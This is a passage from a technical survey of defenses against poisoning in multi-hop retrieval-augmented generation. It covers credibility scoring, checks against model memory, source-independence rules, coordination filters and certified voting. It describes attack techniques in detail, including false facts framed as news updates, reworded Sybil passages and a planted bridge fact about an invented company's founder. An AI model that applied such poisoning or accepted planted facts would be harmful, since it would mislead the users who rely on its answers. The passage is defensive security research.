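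ReliableRAG also uses a score instead of a yes-or-no decision, and it scores every fact in the retrieved documents. Before the system answers a question, one model splits the documents into triples, and a second model, the evaluator, gives each triple a credibility score from 0 to 10. The evaluator is instructed to use its internal knowledge to consider whether the subject and object are real, then whether the stated relation holds between them. In the instructions' examples, the claim that Einstein was the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics scores 0, and the same claim about Röntgen scores 10.

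At question time, the system ranks the triples by

R = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility.

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the triple's vector and the vector of the current query, which is the question plus the chain of facts found so far. Relevance changes at every hop, while credibility stays fixed. Jiang and colleagues set α to 0.4 after trying different values on 100 development questions per dataset.

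The system then extends its chains by beam search, a method that keeps several partial solutions alive at once.

1. For each current chain, it selects the triples with the highest R, leaving out those already used.
2. A selector model sees these triples as lettered options, with option A meaning that the chain already contains enough to answer.
3. The system takes the most probable options and creates one new chain for each.
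4. It multiplies each chain's confidence by the probability of the chosen option, then keeps only the most confident chains.

It repeats this until every chain has stopped or reached the maximum length. A chain built from choices with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, for example, has a confidence of 0.42.

Credibility affects which triples reach the selector, but not the chain's confidence. If (Halden Optics, founded by, Karl Vey) reaches the selector with a mediocre score, that score does not lower the confidence of the chain through Vey, and the chain's next two facts are true. A defender adapting the method could multiply some measure of credibility into the chain's confidence, so that one doubtful link would lower the confidence of the whole chain. Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

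The formula also combines two scores that are on different scales. Cosine similarities between a query and related triples usually lie between 0 and 1, while credibility runs from 0 to 10, and the paper describes no step that rescales them. With α = 0.4, one point of credibility adds 0.6 to R, while raising relevance from 0 to 1 adds only 0.4. Taken literally, the formula ranks triples by credibility and uses relevance mainly to break ties.

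Suppose both founders are obscure, and the evaluator gives Toll a credibility of 6 and Vey a 5. The formula as written ranks Toll first regardless of relevance. If credibility is divided by 10, and relevance is 0.7 for Toll and 0.9 for Vey, then R is 0.64 for Toll and 0.66 for Vey, so the attacker wins by wording the false fact more like the question. Jiang and colleagues describe a trade-off as α varies, which would be surprising if the two terms were on such different scales, so their code may rescale one of them. Anyone reimplementing the method should choose the scaling deliberately and retune α.

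### What the ReliableRAG tests measured

Jiang and colleagues tested 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and, in the main comparison, added one false document per question. They used two settings for scoring credibility. In the "ideal" setting, every Wikipedia document gets a 10 and every false document gets a 1, so the scores reveal which documents are false. In the "evaluator-generated" setting, a model assigns the scores, as it would have to in practice.

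The ideal setting therefore measures how well the rest of the method could work with a perfect evaluator. An operator with perfect labels could simply delete the planted documents.

The table gives the percentage of Llama3-8B's answers that exactly matched the reference answer. Triple-based synthesis (TBS) gives the model only the selected triples, while source-based synthesis (SBS) gives it the documents those triples came from.

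| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, no false document | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| **With one false document:** | | | |
| Ordinary retrieval | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| Excluding low-scored documents, model-generated scores | 38.6 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
| TruthfulRAG | 38.1 | 28.0 | 16.9 |
| ReliableRAG (TBS), no credibility scoring | 37.8 | 30.1 | 17.2 |
| ReliableRAG (TBS), model-generated scores | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
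| ReliableRAG (SBS), model-generated scores | 32.3 | 23.6 | 17.6 |
| ReliableRAG (TBS), ideal scores | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |
| ReliableRAG (SBS), ideal scores | 55.1 | 43.7 | 30.9 |

One false document reduced ordinary retrieval to roughly the level of the model with no retrieval. ReliableRAG with model-generated scores recovered much of the loss, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue it did better than ordinary retrieval without an attack. It beat simply excluding low-scored documents by 6.5 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4.2 on MuSiQue, but by only 1.7 on HotpotQA. TruthfulRAG uses no credibility scores. It builds a knowledge graph and filters conflicting facts by entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and it came within about 3 points of ReliableRAG on every dataset.

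Compared with the row without credibility scoring, the evaluator's scores with TBS added 2.5 points on HotpotQA and 2.3 on MuSiQue, and subtracted 0.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Perfect credibility scores would have added 12 to 16 points. So most of ReliableRAG's practical advantage over ordinary retrieval came from extracting triples and linking them into chains, with little from judging whether they were true.

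The scores helped SBS more, recovering 26 to 41 percent of what perfect scores would have, but SBS still did worse than TBS on all three datasets when a model supplied the scores. Wrongly trusting one triple brings its whole planted document back into the context, so a defender with an imperfect evaluator should give the model only the selected facts, without the documents.

The other ablations are less informative. Removing triple extraction gives exactly the same figures as ordinary retrieval under attack, so this ablation appears to remove the whole method. Removing chain construction lowered the ideal TBS result on HotpotQA from 53.4 percent to at best 47.5 percent.

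### The evaluator as the bottleneck

Jiang and colleagues measured how well their evaluator, GLM-4-Flash, separated genuine material from false. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen genuine item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random scoring would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.86 for whole documents but only 0.67 for single triples. This is a weakness in a method built on scoring triples, though the lower figure may be partly an artifact. False documents also contain true statements, and scoring those highly lowers the AUC even though it is correct. A whole document may also offer clues that a single triple lacks, such as its style or an internal contradiction.

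A stronger evaluator helps. Jiang and colleagues compared three evaluators in a simplified version of the method that passes along the 20 best triples without building chains. The first and last rows below come from other experiments in the paper that apparently used the same setup.

| Source of the credibility scores | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 23.7 | 13.4 |
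| GLM-4-Flash | 34.4 | 23.7 | 15.7 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 38.4 | 27.4 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 41.3 | 30.1 | 20.4 |
| Ideal labels | 47.5 | 30.8 | 22.8 |

The differences among the evaluators, which the paper calls relatively small, look large compared with the gain from perfect labels. On HotpotQA, GLM-4-Flash closed about a quarter of the gap between using no scores and using ideal ones, and Qwen3.5 closed about two-thirds. The ideal results may therefore be easier to reach than the main results suggest, at least for questions about Wikipedia. A larger evaluator may not bring such a gain on private files.

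The test provides limited evidence about planted bridge facts for two reasons. First, according to the paper's appendix, the false documents support a wrong final answer. In its worked example, the question asks which cartoon character the University of Oregon could use as its mascot, and the false document replaces Donald Duck with Mickey Mouse. The results therefore don't show how ReliableRAG handles a planted bridge fact, such as the wrong founder, followed by true facts about that person. Second, GLM-4-Flash wrote the false documents that it later scored as evaluator. A model may be better at recognizing its own falsehoods than a human attacker's, but it could also be worse.

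The paper also gives no results for ReliableRAG without false documents, so its effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

### What consulting memory costs on clean questions

The TrustRAG defense uses internal knowledge in a separate stage, so that stage's overhead is easier to isolate. A filter first groups similar passages and removes suspicious ones. The model then writes out its internal knowledge and resolves conflicts between it and the remaining passages. *TrustRAG* (2025) reports that internal knowledge substantially improved accuracy and resistance to attack.

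Li and colleagues found otherwise when they ran TrustRAG on Natural Questions, a mainly single-hop set, with three planted passages per question. The last two columns of the table cover only questions where at least one planted passage reached the top five. Attack success means the attacker's answer appears in the output.

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
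| Ordinary retrieval | 0.328 | 0.158 | 0.576 |
| TrustRAG, filter only | 0.299 | 0.187 | 0.313 |
| TrustRAG, filter and internal knowledge | 0.217 | 0.167 | 0.270 |

The internal-knowledge stage cut attack success by 4.3 points and clean accuracy by 8.2 points. It also slightly lowered accuracy under attack, so other wrong answers must have replaced some of the attacker's. If 100 of 10,000 questions were attacked this way, the stage would prevent about 4 of the attacker's answers and lose about 810 correct ones.

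The two papers' results probably differ because their models store different amounts of knowledge. The model that Li and colleagues used could answer only 15.5 percent of the questions from memory, so in most conflicts with a genuine passage its memory was wrong. They did not test the second stage on multi-hop questions, where running it at every hop would risk a similar loss each time.

Consulting memory can raise the clean accuracy of larger models. In *PURPOSE*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Astute RAG, which has the model write down what it knows and then reconcile this with the retrieved passages over several rounds. On 100 HotpotQA questions with no attack, it raised accuracy for four of five models, in one case from 60 to 85 percent, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 85 to 78 percent. Whether the check raises or lowers accuracy therefore depends heavily on how much the model knows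 about the collection's subject, which an operator can measure before adopting the check.

### False facts presented as updates

Astute RAG's resistance to poisoning depended on how the attacker worded the falsehood. Most poisoning attacks state a false answer outright, which contradicts the model's memory. PURPOSE avoids the contradiction by presenting the falsehood as news. For a question about Apple's chief executive, the planted document accepts that Tim Cook held the post, then describes an invented announcement in which he steps down and names a successor. The model's memory fits all the earlier facts in the document and can't rule out the new one.

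To write the planted document, the attacker asks a publicly available model about the question, then builds an invented event around the facts it returns. The attacker needs no access to the target system beyond adding one document. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes similar single-document attacks, including CorruptRAG, which labels the true answer outdated. *ToxicRAG*'s own attack adds a causal story for the change and supposedly independent authorities.

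The next table shows Wang and colleagues' results for Astute RAG on HotpotQA. An attack counts as successful if the answer supports the attacker's claim, even if it also supports the true one. The direct claims come from PoisonedRAG, limited here to one document per question.

| Model | Clean accuracy, ordinary retrieval | Clean accuracy, Astute RAG | Direct claim succeeds against Astute RAG | False update succeeds against Astute RAG |
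|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77% | 80% | 20% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77% | 86% | 18% | 77% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 82% | 90% | 8% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 60% | 85% | 11% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 78% | 11% | 23% |

Checking memory worked well against direct claims. False updates succeeded more often than direct claims against every model, but their success rate varied widely, from 23 to 77 percent. PARADOX, an earlier method, outperformed false updates against GPT-5.2, succeeding 41 percent of the time. All five models predate the current generation, which may resist these attacks better.

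Another method, FaithfulRAG, checks retrieved text fact by fact against the model's knowledge, but false updates still succeeded against it 81 to 92 percent of the time on the same questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that checking for contradictions is necessary but not enough, and that a defense should also check that a claimed update is traceable and valid for the time in question.

Countering planted updates by always trusting the model's memory would also reject true updates. If Apple changes its chief executive after the model's training ends, a closed-book check can't distinguish the genuine announcement from a planted one. Clean accuracy on the usual benchmarks hardly measures this failure, because their questions are years old and the models have had time to learn the answers. An operator should build a separate test from facts in the collection that changed after the model's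 training and count how many the check rejects.

Sorting sub-questions by whether their answers can change also helps. A company's founder or a person's birthplace is fixed, so a passage announcing a new one deserves suspicion, and an answer the model recalls with high confidence should count for a lot. A chief executive, an owner or a record holder can change, so the model's memory should never be enough to reject a newer answer. An attacker could still get around this by presenting a false answer to a fixed question as a recent discovery, for example by claiming that newly opened archives identify Karl Vey as the real founder of Halden Optics.

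### Obscure and private facts

The closed-book check would probably not help with Halden Optics. A small lens maker may not appear in the training data, and a company's internal projects and suppliers certainly shouldn't. At best, the model would answer "I don't know", which leaves both founders unconfirmed. A confident wrong guess would be worse, because it could count against the genuine founder, Mira Toll.

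ReliableRAG has a related weakness. Its evaluator first considers whether the entities are authentic and established, so it may give a low score to any triple about an unfamiliar company, true or false. If the triples naming the two founders get the same score, the choice between them depends on relevance, which the attacker can partly control. A system that excludes everything below a fixed score might drop both triples.

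Attackers can also target bridge facts that the model doesn't know. PURPOSE already begins by asking a public model what it knows, and the same questions would reveal which facts those are. The share of bridge facts that a model knows is therefore an optimistic estimate of the share of attacks it will catch.

Before adding a model call at every hop, an operator can sample a few hundred bridge facts from the collection and ask the model about each one several times without documents. The check is worth including as a reason to search again if the model answers 60 percent of them consistently and correctly, but at 5 percent the extra calls would be more useful elsewhere. For private facts, a curated record such as a staff directory or supplier register can replace the model's memory, as long as the people who can add documents to the collection can't edit it.

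## Requiring independent sources for each hop

If the model knows nothing about Halden Optics, the evidence about its founder has to come from the collection. Counting how many retrieved passages agree is an unreliable test, because an attacker who can add one page can usually add five and have a language model reword them in seconds. When Li and colleagues planted three passages per question in their Natural Questions test, at least one reached the top five in 94.1 percent of cases, and all three did, forming a majority, in 52.9 percent. Those passages competed with a shortlist of only 50 genuine ones, but when they were added to the full collection, the attacker still had a majority in 19.9 percent of cases.

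A better rule is to accept a bridge fact only if at least two sources support it and neither got it from the other or from a common source.

### Copying between sources

Database researchers worked on this problem long before RAG existed. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) studied how to find the true value when many sources disagree and some copy from others. A companion paper, *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009), gives the example of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs, the kind of false report that can spread across many sites.

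Dong and colleagues treated shared mistakes as the main sign of copying. Suppose two independent databases are each right 90 percent of the time, and each error is equally likely to be any of ten wrong values. They will agree on the right value in 81 percent of records but on a wrong value in only 0.1 percent. Fifty identical errors in a thousand records would therefore be strong evidence of copying, while hundreds of identical correct values would be weak evidence.

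This method requires a long record of overlapping claims, so it suits supplier feeds and partner databases. A newly planted page has no such record, so another method has to establish its origin.

### A definition based on source roots

*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) defines independence by tracing each item back to its source roots. A root is an original item, such as a signed message or an imported document, that derives from nothing else on record. Two items u and v are independent only if

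Roots(u) ≠ ∅, Roots(v) ≠ ∅ and Roots(u) ∩ Roots(v) = ∅.

Each item must have at least one root that the operator's policy recognizes, and the two items must have none in common. Without the first condition, a page of unknown origin would count as independent of every other page, because it would have no recognized roots to share.

Suppose the attacker in the Halden case issues a press release that names Karl Vey as the founder, and five pages repeat it.

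| Page | Founder named | Root set |
|---|---|---|
| Trade magazine article | Vey | {press release} |
| Business directory entry | Vey | {press release} |
| Local blog post | Vey | {press release} |
| Translated news item | Vey | {press release} |
| Summary written by a language model | Vey | {press release} |
| Anonymous forum post | Vey | ∅ |
| Local history page | Toll | {company registration} |
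| Newspaper profile | Toll | {interview with Toll} |

Six passages name Vey and two name Toll, so counting passages favors Vey. Under the root definition, the two pages that name Toll are independent of each other, but no two of the pages that name Vey are, so a rule requiring two independent sources would accept Toll and reject Vey. The definition is also conservative about mixed evidence, since an article that drew on both the press release and the company registration would be independent of neither.

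He and Yu wrote the definition for the long-term memory of AI agents. An agent may store a summary of a web page, then later retrieve and summarize that summary, until several notes derived from the same page seem to confirm each other. He and Yu call this false corroboration. A document collection that contains machine-written summaries has the same problem, so each summary should inherit the roots of the texts it summarizes.

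Their evidence is limited to 24 hand-written cases, 19 of which contained an unsafe claim. Their full set of rules, which includes root independence, accepted none of the 19 unsafe claims without qualification and kept all five supported claims. A simpler rule based on source labels let 18 of the unsafe claims through. The cases test the logic of the rules, and none involves a language model, a retriever or a multi-hop question.

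The definition also depends on accurate records, and an attacker has reason to hide where a page came from. The system that adds documents should record who uploaded each one and what it derives from, without relying on the document's own text for this information. It can also treat everything from one account as one root. The attacker then needs two identities that the operator recognizes as separate sources, which is harder to get than two pages but not impossible.

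Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, points out that items with separate recorded roots may still depend on an unrecorded common source. In the Halden case, even if the records were honest, the newspaper and the local historian might both have relied on the same family story.

### How misleading copied evidence can be

Bara measured the effect of treating copies as independent evidence. A small language model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies and combined three figures in each memo to estimate the total. Each memo was somewhat inaccurate about the true revenue. Bara then pooled the estimates for each company into a single estimate with a 95 percent interval.

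Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value lies inside the 95 percent interval, so it should be about 0.95. Naive pooling treats all estimates as independent. With 16 estimates from one memo, it had a coverage of 0.400 across 300 companies, while provenance-aware pooling, which allowed for the shared memo, had a coverage of 0.860. When the 16 estimates came from 16 separate memos, both methods reached 0.927. In a simulation with idealized errors, where 16 reports shared one root, coverage was 0.521 for naive pooling and 0.950 for provenance-aware pooling.

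The size of the discount depends on how strongly the reports are correlated. In Bara's model, m reports with correlation ρ are worth

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones. At the estimated correlation of 0.33, 16 reports are worth about 2.7. But the language model also tended to repeat its own reading errors, which the 0.33 leaves out. With Bara's estimate of that effect included, the correlation rises to about 0.81 and the 16 reports are worth about 1.2. Pooling that allowed for both effects brought coverage to between 0.940 and 0.953. Having the same model read a passage 16 times therefore provides little more evidence than having it read the passage once.

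These memos were written honestly and concerned numbers, so the exact figures don't apply to planted founder names. The discount for a planted page should be even larger, because the claim it stems from is false and rereading it can't bring the reader closer to the truth.

### Why the text does not reveal its origin

Many collections don't record where their pages came from, and Bara proves that a defender cannot, in general, recognize copies from the text alone. Suppose two sources agree on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70 percent of the time. Their answer has a 70 percent chance of being right if one copied the other, but a chance of 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 percent, if they are independent. The text is the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the text can give the right confidence in both.

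The text of reports can offer clues about whether they come from independent sources, but those clues may mislead. Bara grouped the reports in each set of four by the similarity of their embeddings (the vectors that represent their meaning). The average number of groups changed by 1.425 when the style of the written explanations changed, but by only 0.040 when the number of true sources went from one to four.

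An attacker can exploit this by rewording. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) presents a test for such attacks. In a Sybil attack, a single party poses as many. For each of 2,982 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, one language model wrote six passages that supported the same wrong answer in different words. A second model rejected groups in which three or more passages supported only the correct answer. On average, two passages in a group shared 32 percent of their combined vocabulary.

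For comparison, Lee and Kim made nearly identical copies for a subset of 500 questions. A filter that flagged pairs with at least 60 percent shared vocabulary caught every group of copies and none of the reworded groups. Filters based on embeddings did better, but they also flagged genuine passages on the same topic:

| Similarity needed for a flag | Reworded groups caught | Genuine same-topic pairs flagged |
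|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The middle row's false-flag rate of 1.8 percent is low for a single pair, but ten retrieved passages form 45 pairs. If all ten passages are genuine and cover the same topic, and each pair triggers a flag independently, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.982⁴⁵, or 56 percent. Real pairs are not independent, but an operator should still measure false flags per question rather than per pair.

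Rewording also made the planted passages more persuasive. Lee and Kim gave Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, six planted passages, two genuine ones that supported the right answer and two fillers. The model gave the attacker's answer to 22.8 percent of questions when the planted passages were reworded and 4.0 percent when they were copies. With copies, it more often abstained or gave some other wrong answer, and it answered correctly less than 20 percent of the time in both cases. It apparently treated varied wording as a sign of separate sources.

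With ordinary retrieval instead of a fixed set of passages, the same model's accuracy fell from 46.7 percent to 34.9 percent under attack, and it gave the attacker's answer to 17.6 percent of questions. Lee and Kim repeated the fixed-passage test on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where five models gave the attacker's answer 12 to 21 percent of the time. The planted passages supported a wrong final answer, so these figures don't measure the effect of a planted bridge fact.

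### CoordGuard: removing groups that look coordinated

A defender who doesn't know the passages' provenance can look for signs of coordination across the retrieved set. Li and colleagues propose CoordGuard, a defense based on the assumption that planted passages must resemble the question to get retrieved and resemble each other because they promote the same claim.

1. For each pair of retrieved passages, it multiplies their similarity to each other by the lower of their two similarities to the question.
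2. It links the pairs whose scores are unusually high for that question. Linked passages form a group.
3. It scores each group by how similar its members are, how relevant they are to the question and how many there are.
4. It removes the group with the highest score, either every time or only when the score exceeds a threshold set on clean questions.

The check takes about 33 milliseconds per question and needs no extra call to the language model. As in the earlier TrustRAG table, an attack succeeds if the attacker's answer appears, and success is measured only on questions where a planted passage reached the model. Li and colleagues report the change in clean accuracy for HotpotQA.

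| Dataset | Defense | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 32.8% | 15.8% | 57.6% |
| Natural Questions | CoordGuard, always removes | 19.2% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Natural Questions | CoordGuard, with threshold | 31.5% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| HotpotQA | None | Baseline | 28.1% | 73.5% |
| HotpotQA | CoordGuard, always removes | 1.6 points lower | 28.4% | 30.9% |

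On HotpotQA, CoordGuard prevented more than half of the attacker's answers while only slightly reducing clean accuracy. This was a better result than that of TrustRAG's filtering stage, which left attack success at 42.9 percent. But accuracy under attack barely changed, because removing the planted passages mostly replaced the attacker's answer with a different wrong answer.

The threshold makes a large difference when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions retrieve planted passages. Based on the Natural Questions figures, always removing a group would prevent about 41 of the attacker's answers and lose about 1,350 correct ones. With the threshold, CoordGuard would prevent about 25 and lose about 130, a loss small enough to be due to chance.

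CoordGuard works worst against a single planted passage, which is the basic Halden attack. In a test that held the question and the genuine evidence fixed, it reduced attack success from 48.4 to 21.3 percent with one planted passage, and from 57.8 to 8.1 percent with three. If one planted page names Vey and two genuine pages name Toll, the genuine pair may be the most tightly linked group, and CoordGuard could then remove it and keep the planted page. CoordGuard also removed genuine evidence on clean questions. In 80 percent of the cases where it reduced accuracy on Natural Questions, it had removed a group that contained all the supporting evidence.

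So two agreeing pages can count as corroboration under the independent-source rule and as a sign of attack under CoordGuard. A defender who uses both should let CoordGuard remove only pages of unknown origin, and exempt pages with independent roots on record. This combination is untested, but it would at least stop CoordGuard from deleting the evidence that the independent-source rule requires.

Replacing deleted passages with lower-ranked ones may recover some of the lost answers. When Li and colleagues did this on Natural Questions, the share of right answers rose from 21.0 to 40.2 percent among questions where the attack had originally succeeded. But those lower-ranked passages were free of planted text by design, and an attacker who plants many pages could occupy the lower ranks too.

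### RAGDefender and the variety of multi-hop evidence

RAGDefender, which Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) present in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, also removes passages that resemble each other too closely. It first estimates how many planted passages are present, using different methods for single-hop and multi-hop questions, and then decides which to remove.

For a single-hop question, the defense splits the retrieved passages into two clusters, then uses the most distinctive keywords to decide whether the planted passages form the larger or the smaller one. This works less well for multi-hop questions because the genuine evidence is more varied. The Halden question needs separate passages about a lens maker, the childhood of Mira Toll and the river in Arnsby. These have little in common, while several planted passages that promote one claim are likely to be similar.

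For multi-hop questions, RAGDefender calculates each passage's mean and median similarity to the others. It estimates the number of planted passages by counting those whose mean and median both exceed the overall mean and median. In slides on the method, Kim, Lee and Koo show four passages with mean similarities of 0.10, 0.04, 0.14 and 0.15. The overall mean is 0.11, so only the last two exceed it. Their medians also exceed the overall median, so RAGDefender estimates that two passages are planted. It then finds the most similar pairs and removes the two passages that feature most strongly in them.

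The slides define the overall median as the median of all the similarities, but the formula in the paper uses the median of the passages' own medians, so anyone implementing this should check which one the code uses. With the paper's formula, at most half of the passages can exceed the overall median, so the estimate of how many were planted can never be more than half. If eight of ten retrieved passages were planted, at least three planted ones would remain.

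Kim, Lee and Koo tested RAGDefender in three RAG designs on HotpotQA, with six planted passages for every genuine one:

| RAG design | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Accuracy under attack, undefended | Accuracy under attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlendedRAG | 94% | 45% | 18% | 44% |
| REPLUG | 81% | 32% | 22% | 48% |
| SELF-RAG | 62% | 24% | 33% | 68% |

RAGDefender restored many correct answers, which CoordGuard did not do on HotpotQA. The two tests used different models and different numbers of planted passages, so they don't show which defense is better. According to the slides, RAGDefender reduced accuracy by up to 2 percent on clean data, where it kept 97 percent of the passages containing the answer. It took about 0.8 seconds per question on an ordinary processor and behaved inconsistently when the system retrieved more than ten documents.

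The clean result may be optimistic for collections where many documents repeat the same facts. The single-hop tests used one genuine answer passage per question, along with loosely related ones, so RAGDefender had little genuine agreement to mistake for an attack. If ten internal reports all name the same supplier, RAGDefender could remove several of them.

The multi-hop mode also assumes that the evidence for all hops is retrieved together. A system that searches hop by hop handles a single-hop question at each step, and genuine passages about who founded Halden Optics will resemble each other. The single-hop mode probably suits such a system better, though Kim, Lee and Koo did not test either mode with hop-by-hop search.

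### The price in coverage

Requiring two independent roots also blocks true facts that only one source reports. If a share f of bridge facts has two independent roots in the collection, a chain of n independent hops meets the requirement with probability fⁿ. For f = 0.7 and n = 3, this is 0.7³ = 0.343, so only about 34 percent of three-hop chains can be fully corroborated, even if retrieval finds every relevant page.

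| Facts with two independent roots | Two-hop chains | Three-hop chains | Four-hop chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |

To corroborate 90 percent of three-hop chains, a collection would need two independent roots for 96.5 percent of its facts. Sources tend to cluster around well-known subjects, which would lower that requirement. If 70 percent of facts had two roots (f = 0.7) and those facts fell in the same chains, as many as 70 percent of three-hop chains could be corroborated. An operator can measure the real share by sampling past questions and counting the independent roots that support each bridge fact.

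One trusted source can often replace two ordinary ones. Suppose the company keeps a supplier register that outsiders can't edit, and the rule accepts any fact in the register without a second source. If the register contains half of the facts that lack a second independent source, the share of facts the rule accepts (f) rises from 70 to 85 percent, and three-hop coverage rises from 34 to 61 percent.

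### Where to apply the requirement

The strictest option is to require two independent sources at every hop. This blocks an attacker who has only one recognized identity, even when the model has no knowledge of the fact and retrieval returns only the planted page. But if 70 percent of hops have two such sources, the rule also blocks about two-thirds of clean three-hop questions. That could be acceptable for a small, well-sourced collection, but not for most general assistants.

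The defense can block fewer clean chains by requiring a second root only at hops that another check flags, such as one where HoG-GRAG finds two founders or the model confidently recalls a different name. Suppose those checks flag 10 percent of clean hops, and 30 percent of the flagged facts lack a second root. The requirement then stops 3 percent of clean hops, and 91 percent of clean three-hop chains pass. If every flagged fact lacked a second root, 73 percent would still pass.

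A planted fact can still pass without raising any doubt. If retrieval returns only the page about Vey and the model has never heard of the company, both checks may miss the planted fact. An operator could count "I don't know" as a doubt, but in a private collection that might apply to almost every hop, which would bring back the burden of the strict rule.

The requirement can also depend on the stakes. A system might require two independent sources at every hop before it approves a payment or gives medical advice, and use the less demanding rule elsewhere. If 5 percent of questions are high-stakes and 34 percent of those can be fully corroborated, the rest, about 3.3 percent of all questions, will require a person to decide or the system to abstain.

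For most systems, the best starting point seems to be the less demanding rule, with a strict exception for high-stakes answers. When a hop fails the requirement, another search may help, although it may find only more planted pages. Voting over several answers doesn't add an independent source if they all use the same page. The system should at least name the fact that lacks a second source, so that a person can check who founded Halden Optics without also verifying Brackwell and the Senn.

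## Running several reasoning paths and combining their answers

Voting protects a system only if a planted passage can influence few of the votes. One way to ensure this is to have the model answer from each retrieved passage separately, so that a planted passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach isolate-then-aggregate and uses it in a defense named RobustRAG.

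1. It splits the retrieved passages into groups. By default, each of ten passages forms its own group.
2. It asks the model the question once per group and allows "I don't know" as an answer.
3. It combines the answers by a rule that limits how much any one group can contribute.

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "Everest is the highest" mean the same thing but don't match. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those whose count reaches a threshold. The model then answers from these keywords without seeing the passages. Another version combines the next-word probabilities from each group of passages as it writes the answer.

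### What the certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no attacker with up to t planted passages can make the system answer a given question wrongly. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, two of them planted. The eight genuine passages produce six votes for the right answer and two for another. The planted passages can raise the other answer to at most four votes, so the right answer wins whatever they contain. In general, the right answer is safe if its lead among the genuine passages exceeds t. The proof covers an adaptive attacker because it does not depend on the planted text.

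Xiang and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of questions for which they can prove that the answer stays correct. With one planted passage in ten, RobustRAG with Mistral-7B had a certified accuracy of 71 percent on multiple-choice news questions and 38 percent on free-text ones. Without an attack, it answered 71 percent of the free-text questions correctly, compared with 69 percent for the undefended system. An answer without a certificate can still be right. In simulated attacks, the attacker's answer appeared at most 15 percent of the time. Each test used 100 questions or fewer, so the percentages are approximate.

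Computing the certificate requires knowing the right answer and which passages are genuine, so it can be used to measure a defense on test data but not to verify an answer to a live question. A live system can make a weaker check. If the winning answer leads by more than t votes, it would still lead after losing any t of them. So if the attacker planted no more than t passages, it is also the leading answer among the genuine passages, though those could still be mistaken.

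### Why isolation fails on the whole question

No single passage answers the Halden question. Read alone, each genuine passage should produce "I don't know", although together they contain the answer.

Isolation can help an attacker here. A planted passage stating that the Senn runs through the birthplace of Halden Optics' founder would be the only passage to produce an answer. For short answers, RobustRAG's keyword threshold is 0.2 times the number of passages that gave an answer, capped at 3. With one answering passage, the threshold is 0.2, so a single mention of the Senn survives. The threshold removes the keywords of a lone planted passage only if at least five genuine passages also give answers.

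Larger groups are more likely to contain all the passages a question needs, but they leave fewer groups to outvote a corrupted one. Suppose ten passages are split at random into equal groups, and a two-hop question needs two of them, one for each fact. Those two land in the same group one time in nine with groups of two, and four times in nine with groups of five. But groups of five leave only two groups, so one planted passage can force a tie.

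Isolation did less damage on HotpotQA than this reasoning suggests. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested RobustRAG on that dataset with a single search per question. Adding RobustRAG changed clean accuracy from 55 to 57 percent with Mistral-7B and from 55 to 44 percent with Vicuna-7B. Models can probably answer some HotpotQA questions from memory or from one passage, and partial answers may supply useful keywords. MuSiQue would be a harder test, since small models can answer few of its questions from memory.

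### Isolating within each hop

Xiang and colleagues tested only single-hop tasks, but they suggest splitting a complex question into single-hop sub-questions and applying RobustRAG to each. One passage can answer a sub-question such as "Who founded Halden Optics?", so the system can still find the correct answer when it reads each passage in isolation. Bridge entities are also easier to count than free text, because the system can merge different spellings of a name and take a simple vote.

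The system should pass only the winning name to the next hop. If it also passes along the retrieved passages or the model's notes, a planted passage whose answer loses the vote at hop 1 can still influence hop 2.

Two genuine pages naming Toll would outvote one page naming Vey. But a lead of one vote doesn't pass the live check for t = 1, because the system can't rule out that one of the Toll pages is the planted one. Passing the check would take three genuine pages. In general, when the genuine pages agree, t + 1 of them are enough to outvote t planted passages, and 2t + 1 are enough for the system to confirm that the win is safe. A small lens maker may have only one genuine page. The vote is then tied, and the system should search again or abstain.

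### Extending the guarantee to the whole chain

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a review of attacks and defenses, point out that existing guarantees cover a single round of retrieval. They don't cover research in which the evidence from one round determines the next query. The extension below is a derivation from RobustRAG's certificate, not a result that Xiang and colleagues proved or tested. It needs four conditions:

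1. At every hop, at most t of the retrieved passages are planted.
2. The evaluator computes each hop's certificate for a query that contains the correct bridge entity.
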